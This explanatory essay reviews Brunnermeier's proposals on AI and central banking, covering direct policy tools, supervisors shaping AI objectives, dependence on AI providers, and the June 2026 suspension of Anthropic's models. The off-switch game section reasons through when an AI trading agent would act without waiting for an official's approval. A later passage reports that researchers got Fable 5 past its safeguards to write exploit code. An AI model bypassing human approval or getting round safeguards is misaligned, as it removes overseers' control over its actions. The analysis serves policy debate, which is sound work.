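A central bank that can't understand traders, and can be manipulated by them, may prefer to bypass them. Brunnermeier mentions three ways it could do so. It could buy and sell bonds of every maturity to set long-term rates itself, direct credit to particular borrowers, or offer the public a digital currency that pays interest. If it raised the interest rate on that currency by one percentage point, someone holding $10,000 of it would earn another $100 a year, regardless of what bond traders thought.

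Central banks in many emerging economies already rely on direct tools because their bond markets are small. They limit lending, trade foreign currency, and set reserve requirements, the share of deposits that banks may not lend out. If banks hold $100 billion of deposits and the requirement rises from 10 to 15 per cent, they can lend $85 billion instead of $90 billion. The central bank doesn't need to know how an AI trader would interpret the change. But the tool is crude, because it restricts loans for a promising factory as much as loans for a speculative block of flats. The state also gets a larger role in deciding who receives credit.

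A central bank that bypasses markets also learns less from them. Brunnermeier thinks it would lose little, because AI trading would already have made prices hard to interpret. Whether he is right depends on how hard to interpret they become, and the evidence so far is that AI makes prices reflect some news faster.

Brunnermeier thinks direct tools could also serve as a threat. If indebted funds warn that a rate rise will cut off credit to companies, a central bank that can lend to companies itself has less reason to give in. The Fed lent to companies directly in October 2008, when it began buying short-term debt from those that could no longer sell it to investors. The threat works only if the money bypasses the funds, because buying the funds' bonds would give them the rescue they had planned on.

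Setting long-term rates directly may also give traders a new target. In 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia promised to keep the yield on three-year government bonds near 0.25 per cent, and later near 0.1 per cent. In October 2021 traders decided that the bank would have to raise rates sooner than it had said, and sold the bonds. The yield rose far above the target, and the bank dropped the policy in early November. Suppose a trader borrows $1 billion of such bonds and sells them while the yield is 0.1 per cent. If the yield rises to 0.8 per cent, their price falls by about 2 per cent and she gains about $20 million. If the target holds, she loses little more than the cost of borrowing the bonds. Brunnermeier lists yield caps among the policies that set central banks and traders against each other, so this version of the proposal could increase the danger he wants to avoid.

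Warsh would like the Fed to move in the opposite direction. Its holdings of bonds and other assets grew from under $1 trillion before the 2008 crisis to about $9 trillion in 2022 and are now around $6.8 trillion, according to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026). Derby (2026), in *Fed's Warsh says any balance sheet policy change won't be a surprise*, quotes his view that such a large balance sheet "borders on fiscal policy", meaning decisions about public money that belong to elected politicians. He wants the interest rate to be the Fed's main tool. A task force is due to send its recommendations to the Fed's rate-setters early in 2027. But Reuters adds that unless the Fed changes how it controls interest rates, it can't shrink its holdings much further without risking turmoil in short-term lending markets.

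Brunnermeier's and Warsh's positions are easier to reconcile if the central bank keeps direct tools in reserve. In July Warsh told the Senate that the Fed's portfolio should be as small as practical but that the Fed could expand it in a crisis, according to the Austrian news agency APA's *Fed-Chef Warsh für "schlankere Bilanz" der Notenbank aus* (2026). To lend to companies in an emergency, a central bank needs the legal power and the staff to judge borrowers, but not a large stock of bonds. Using direct tools every month, as Brunnermeier's comparison with emerging economies suggests, would be incompatible with what Warsh wants.

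### Machines that are unsure what people want

Brunnermeier's last proposal is for anyone who wants to avoid blunt rules "at any price". Supervisors would work with AI companies to influence the objectives of the models that banks and funds use. Developers would design a model to treat its instructions as incomplete evidence of what people want, rather than as a complete objective. The model would try to infer the central bank's preferences from what the central bank does.

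The idea comes from the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. A machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. It wants whatever is best for that person but isn't sure what that is. Suppose an AI agent is considering a large sale of government bonds. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the sale is worth 10 to the central bank and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Its choices have these average values:

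- Sell at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for an official who knows what she wants: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the official allows the sale only if it is good for the central bank. The agent has a reason to let people switch it off because it is uncertain what the sale is worth. If it were certain that the sale was worth 10, it would gain nothing by asking.

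The result also depends on how well the official judges. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the sale is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. If she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, the agent does better by selling without asking. In Brunnermeier's scenario, officials do not understand what AI agents are doing, so their decisions might be little better than chance. The agent would then have no reason to defer when people most needed it to. An official may still know what she wants, such as stable bond prices, even if she cannot tell how the sale would affect them. The agent could tell her, but she would have to trust its forecast.

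A central bank's behaviour is also a poor guide to what it wants. An agent that studied the rescues of 2008 and 2023 might infer that central banks like rescuing banks, though officials would much rather have avoided it. If the central bank also made some decisions at random, as Brunnermeier suggests, its wishes would be even harder to infer. An agent that did learn exactly how much damage a central bank would tolerate would know what a trader needs to exploit it. The agent's owner would have a strong reason to use that knowledge, since the owner wants profits and may not share the central bank's aims.

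### The precedent of banks' own risk models

Brunnermeier would base such cooperation on Basel II, which let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models if their supervisors approved. Supervisors could similarly examine and approve the AI models that financial firms use. The choice is odd because he argues elsewhere in the paper that finely tuned rules encourage banks to game them, and Basel II is a leading example of such rules.

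Under the standard version of Basel II, a bank with $1 billion of ordinary company loans needed $80 million of capital. If its own model rated the loans half as risky, it needed $40 million. Banks therefore gained from models that made their loans look safe. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks and found that those using their own models systematically underreported risk, more so when they had more to gain. In 2013 the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes the rules, had large banks assess the same hypothetical loans. It concluded that differences between their models could move a bank's capital ratio from 10 per cent to 8 or 12 per cent.

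Supervisors' approval of a bank's models did not guarantee its safety. In June 2007 Britain's regulator approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The bank expected to need less capital and announced a 30 per cent increase in its dividend in July. In September it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support, and its depositors queued to withdraw their money. It failed because it could no longer borrow, not because its loans had gone bad, but the capital it planned to pay out would still have helped.

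The Basel Committee kept internal models, but in 2017 it agreed that a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. If the $1 billion of loans were all the bank had, it would need at least $58 million of capital, whatever its model calculated. The regulators backed a finely tuned rule with a blunt one, so a central bank that helped to shape AI models would probably need blunt limits as well.

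Those supervisors could at least read the banks' formulas and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. They could not read an AI agent's objective in the same way, or tell from a good record in calm years how it would behave in a crisis. If they pressed every developer towards the same objective, they might also make AI systems act more alike, which Rajan thinks may be the greatest danger of these systems.

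### Rajan's verdict

Rajan listed the four proposals at Jackson Hole without criticizing them individually. He described Brunnermeier's suggestions as "intended to generate debate" and praised him for raising the concerns, but concluded that policy changes "require more experience and debate". His caution is easy to justify for the lottery, which could let sound banks fail, and for direct control of long-term rates, which has already gone wrong in Australia. It is less convincing for limits on borrowing and simple capital ratios, because regulators have decades of experience with both.

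If Brunnermeier is right about traps, a central bank that waits for experience might not learn from it, because it could mistake a rescue that AI traders had manoeuvred it into for a response to an ordinary crisis. Supervisors could reduce that risk by starting now to collect records of which AI systems large funds use and what those systems bought in the months before each rescue. They could also begin with changes that are easy to reverse, such as raising a capital ratio by half a point, which a regulator can undo if lending falls too far. A central bank can't bring back a sound bank that it let fail because of a lottery.

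## Dependence on a few AI providers and the speed of change

A regulator can reverse a small change in a capital ratio within months, but banks that come to depend on AI may find it much harder to stop using it. Brunnermeier thinks the outcome depends partly on how fast the change comes. He describes the transition as a race between AI's understanding, which advances with each new model, and society's understanding, which advances more slowly. Regulators can vet an AI system before its release only if society understands it well enough, so he thinks people lose control as the gap widens.

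### Two loops that could widen the gap

The more work people hand to AI, the more AI companies can learn from their requests. If the companies use what they learn to improve their models, people have a reason to hand over more work. Brunnermeier calls this the Learning Loop. Suppose a bank asks a model whether to sell $500 million of bonds. The AI company finds out what the bank holds and that it may sell before the bank gets an answer. Brunnermeier credits this point to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who wrote about it in July 2026.

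An AI company could eventually know more about its customers than they know about themselves. A driver usually knows better than her insurer how likely she is to crash, but with enough data on similar drivers, the insurer might know better. It could then overcharge her if she underestimates how safe she is. Brunnermeier and two co-authors call this problem inverse selection.

Customers can weaken the Learning Loop by withholding their data. Contracts with large companies often forbid AI developers to train on the companies' data. On 10 June 2026 Microsoft stopped its employees from using Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 because of fears about data retention, according to FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models*. A saver who asks a chatbot about her pension has much less bargaining power than a large company.

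The Complexity Loop works through the market. A fund manager might be able to follow a market with ten AI agents but not one with a thousand, so she buys an agent of her own, which makes the market slightly harder for everyone else to follow. Brunnermeier doesn't measure either loop. He adds that AI companies have little reason to slow down for society's sake, because other people bear most of the harm if society's understanding suffers.

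### The J-curve and the tipping point

Brunnermeier illustrates the race with a diagram. AI's understanding climbs during the transition and then levels off. Societal understanding follows a J-shaped curve, falling at first as deception and confusion spread, then rising as people learn and build new institutions. The fall is deeper when the transition is faster. If societal understanding falls below a tipping point, society does not recover. People then understand AI too poorly to regulate it, so the gap widens further and one failure leads to others.

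He writes down no equation for this, but a simple one behaves in the way he describes:

yearly change in the gap = r + kg − c

The size of the gap is g, r is how much new models add to it each year, and c is how much people reduce it each year through research, teaching and better institutions. The strength of the two loops, through which the gap increases its own growth, is k. Suppose r is 2, c is 4 and k is 0.1. A gap of 10 then shrinks by 1 in a year, a gap of 30 grows by 1, and the tipping point is 20. If a burst of new models adds an extra 12 in one year, a gap of 10 jumps to 21 and keeps growing. If the same models arrive over twelve years and add an extra 1 each year, the gap stays at 10 and shrinks afterwards.

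Society can raise the tipping point from 20 to 30 either by cutting r from 2 to 1 or by raising c from 4 to 5. This is why Brunnermeier wants to contain the gap but does not conclude that innovation has to slow down. However, his proposal to block the release of any model until supervisors have a better one would slow innovation.

Brunnermeier drew the curves in his diagram without estimating them from data, and nobody knows where the tipping point lies or whether there is one. If k were zero, there would be no tipping point. He also gives no reason why AI's understanding should level off. If it kept rising at the same rate, people would have to learn at that rate to stop the gap from growing.

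### How to measure the gap

In his conclusion, Brunnermeier asks for a measure of the gap, so that the race can be "tracked rather than merely asserted". Measuring it is difficult because he defines understanding one question at a time and gives no way to combine the questions into one curve.

Researchers could still measure the gap for one question at a time. They could change the conditions in a simulated bond market, have traders predict the AI agents' next bids, and have the agents predict the traders' next sales. Suppose the traders were right 60 per cent of the time and the agents 65 per cent. If researchers repeated the test a year later with newer models and got 50 and 75 per cent, the gap would have grown from 5 percentage points to 25. Because societal understanding includes what experts know, a team of specialists should also get a few months to study the agents before making its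 own predictions.

### Skills and fallback systems that decay

Even a society that avoids the tipping point could become unable to do without AI. Brunnermeier compares this to satellite navigation, which has made paper maps hard to buy and people worse at finding their way. He cites no data on skills, but recent studies of professionals give his argument some support.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI in colonoscopies to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The mix of patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

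In a randomised experiment reported by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in January 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. Among the AI users, those who had asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had just let the AI write the code. This may be why Go players improved after AlphaGo, since they studied the machine's moves and then had to play without it.

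Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) described an older case that is closer to finance. An accounting firm had relied for years on software to track fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they had forgotten how to do much of the work themselves.

Practice could slow such losses. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and a bank could similarly have its loan officers decide one day's applications each month without AI. Brunnermeier thinks a separate trading venue for people would also help by preserving their trading skills.

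Equipment can decay too. As people switch to digital payments, banks close cash machines and cut back on cash depots and transport, which nobody can rebuild quickly after a cyberattack. Brunnermeier gives the example of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, when he says card payments failed and only cash worked. But many cash machines also lost power, so cash mainly helped people who already had some. The Dutch central bank has since advised households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child. A bank would likewise have to arrange a fallback for its AI in advance, because it could hardly sign a contract with a new supplier and test a new model on the day it lost the old one.

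### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defence against hackers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5.21 pm on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

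The Commerce Department issued the order under export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of the law as novel. The department had previously advised that using software remotely did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. But according to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the administration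 had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models became available again on 1 July.

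The withdrawal seems to have done banks little harm. The models were three days old, so hardly any bank could have come to depend on them. In a letter dated the day before Mythos 5's release, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that five large US banks, including JPMorgan and Citi, had reported having access to Mythos. But American Banker named no bank whose operations the withdrawal had disrupted, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries.

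Some bank employees in Hong Kong lost access to all of Anthropic's models. JPMorgan removed Claude from its list of approved models there the following week, after Goldman Sachs had imposed a similar restriction. Asianet Newsable cites a Financial Times report that attributed JPMorgan's decision to the wording of Anthropic's usage terms, while Semafor also mentions pressure from the US government. A bank can therefore lose access to a model in one city while the model still works elsewhere.

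The law firm Steptoe pointed out that global firms might have to use citizenship to decide which employees may use which tools. For example, if 200 of a bank's 1,000 employees in New York were foreign nationals, the bank might have to give them a different model from colleagues who did the same job.

### A stress test for losing a model

The June withdrawal, which Brunnermeier does not mention, closely matches a scenario he proposes for stress tests. Central banks already test whether banks would survive events such as a deep recession. He wants them to also test what would happen if a widely used AI model broke down, was successfully attacked or suddenly became unavailable. Supervisors would check whether banks and market infrastructure could switch to a rival model or an older one and keep their critical functions running.

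Having another model available is not enough to pass such a test. Suppose a bank's model screens a million payments a day for fraud and sends 1,000 of them to employees, who can check 2,000. An older model that is worse at recognising honest payments might send them 10,000. The bank could switch in an hour, but it would then have to delay 8,000 payments a day or let them through unchecked.

Banks would also have to take the test together, because a bank that tested only its own systems would miss the extra load from other banks switching providers. If one AI company handles 60 per cent of banks' requests and another handles 40 per cent, the loss of the larger one would leave the other with two and a half times its usual load.

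The June withdrawal was an easy version of the test, because customers could go back to the same company's older models. An attack on the company might take those down too. Rival models may not be available either. According to Mayer Brown, another developer released its newest models on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A demanding test would therefore remove the newest models of several American companies at once.

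The idea has support outside academia. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British House of Commons urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests.

### What supervisors do now

Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), and many share suppliers. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44 per cent of all the model suppliers that firms named. For cloud computing, the top three accounted for 73 per cent.

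In November, the European Central Bank published a study of these risks, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that firms could face the same risks even when they used AI for different tasks. For example, a fault in one model could stop fraud checks at one bank and lending at another at the same time.

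The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for banks since January 2025, requires them to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. It also lets authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. The authorities' first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The United Kingdom's regime for critical third parties gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose failure could affect several financial firms, as Raconteur explains. US regulators mainly hold each bank responsible for managing its suppliers, though they can also examine some suppliers themselves.

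These rules can make suppliers more reliable, but they would not have let a European supervisor keep Fable 5 running after Washington's order. Brunnermeier regards dependence on foreign technology as the extreme case of concentration, because a state without a domestic backup may be unable to enforce its own rules. Frank Elderson of the ECB's executive board has also warned about Europe's reliance on outside suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that the withdrawal may convince customers not to build their future on American AI.

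### Easier switching and Rajan's objection

Brunnermeier wants AI models to become more like a commodity, such as wheat, which a buyer can get from many sellers. He calls for early regulation that discourages AI companies from making their products too different from one another and keeps it easy to switch between them. This would also limit how much a few companies could charge. He fears that such companies could lobby to hold off regulation, and notes how long regulators took to catch up with the railways.

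Rajan agreed that concentration is a real worry but objected that these measures "exacerbate logical concentration", meaning that more companies would own the models but the models would be more alike. If five companies sold nearly identical models, a bank could easily switch if one went bankrupt, but all five models would probably miss the same frauds. Brunnermeier's proposal also conflicts with his own calls for varied trading systems and varied panels of AI checkers.

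Regulators could reduce the conflict by standardising how banks connect to models while leaving the models themselves different. A common format for sending requests and keeping records would let a bank change suppliers without rewriting its software.

But some of the conflict would remain. If two models disagree on only 2 per cent of loan applications, a bank can replace one with the other with little disruption, but it learns little by using one to check the other. If they disagree on 20 per cent, the check may be more useful, but switching models would change one in five decisions. A supervisor might reasonably want similar models for routine work that must never stop, and different ones for checking and trading.

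### Whether open-weight models solve the problem

Cheap models that anyone can download already make concentration less worrying. Brunnermeier himself cites two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 (early 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (mid-2026), which performed almost as well as the best Western models at a fraction of the cost. Both are open-weight, so a bank can keep a copy on its own computers and the developer cannot switch it off. In Anthropic's tests, an older Kimi model did as well as Fable 5 on the task that led to the June order.

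An open-weight model protects a bank well against a supplier that raises its prices or disappears. It offers less protection against a government, which could forbid banks to use Chinese models. A bank without enough computers of its own would also have to run the model on a rented cloud, and the cloud market is more concentrated than the market for models. If thousands of firms ran the same model, an attacker who found a flaw could exploit it against all of them, while each firm would have to install the fix itself.

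Competition from cheap models can also hurt investors. When R1 became popular in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In early 2026, according to Brunnermeier, fears that AI agents would replace business software wiped out about a fifth of the software industry's market value within weeks. He wants stress tests to cover such sudden losses too. The Brussels Times reports in *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026) that the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujcic, warned in November that euro area investment funds had significantly increased their exposure to AI. If a fund held 30 per cent of its assets in AI-related shares and their price halved, a saver would lose 15 per cent of her money in the fund, even if every bank could switch models easily.
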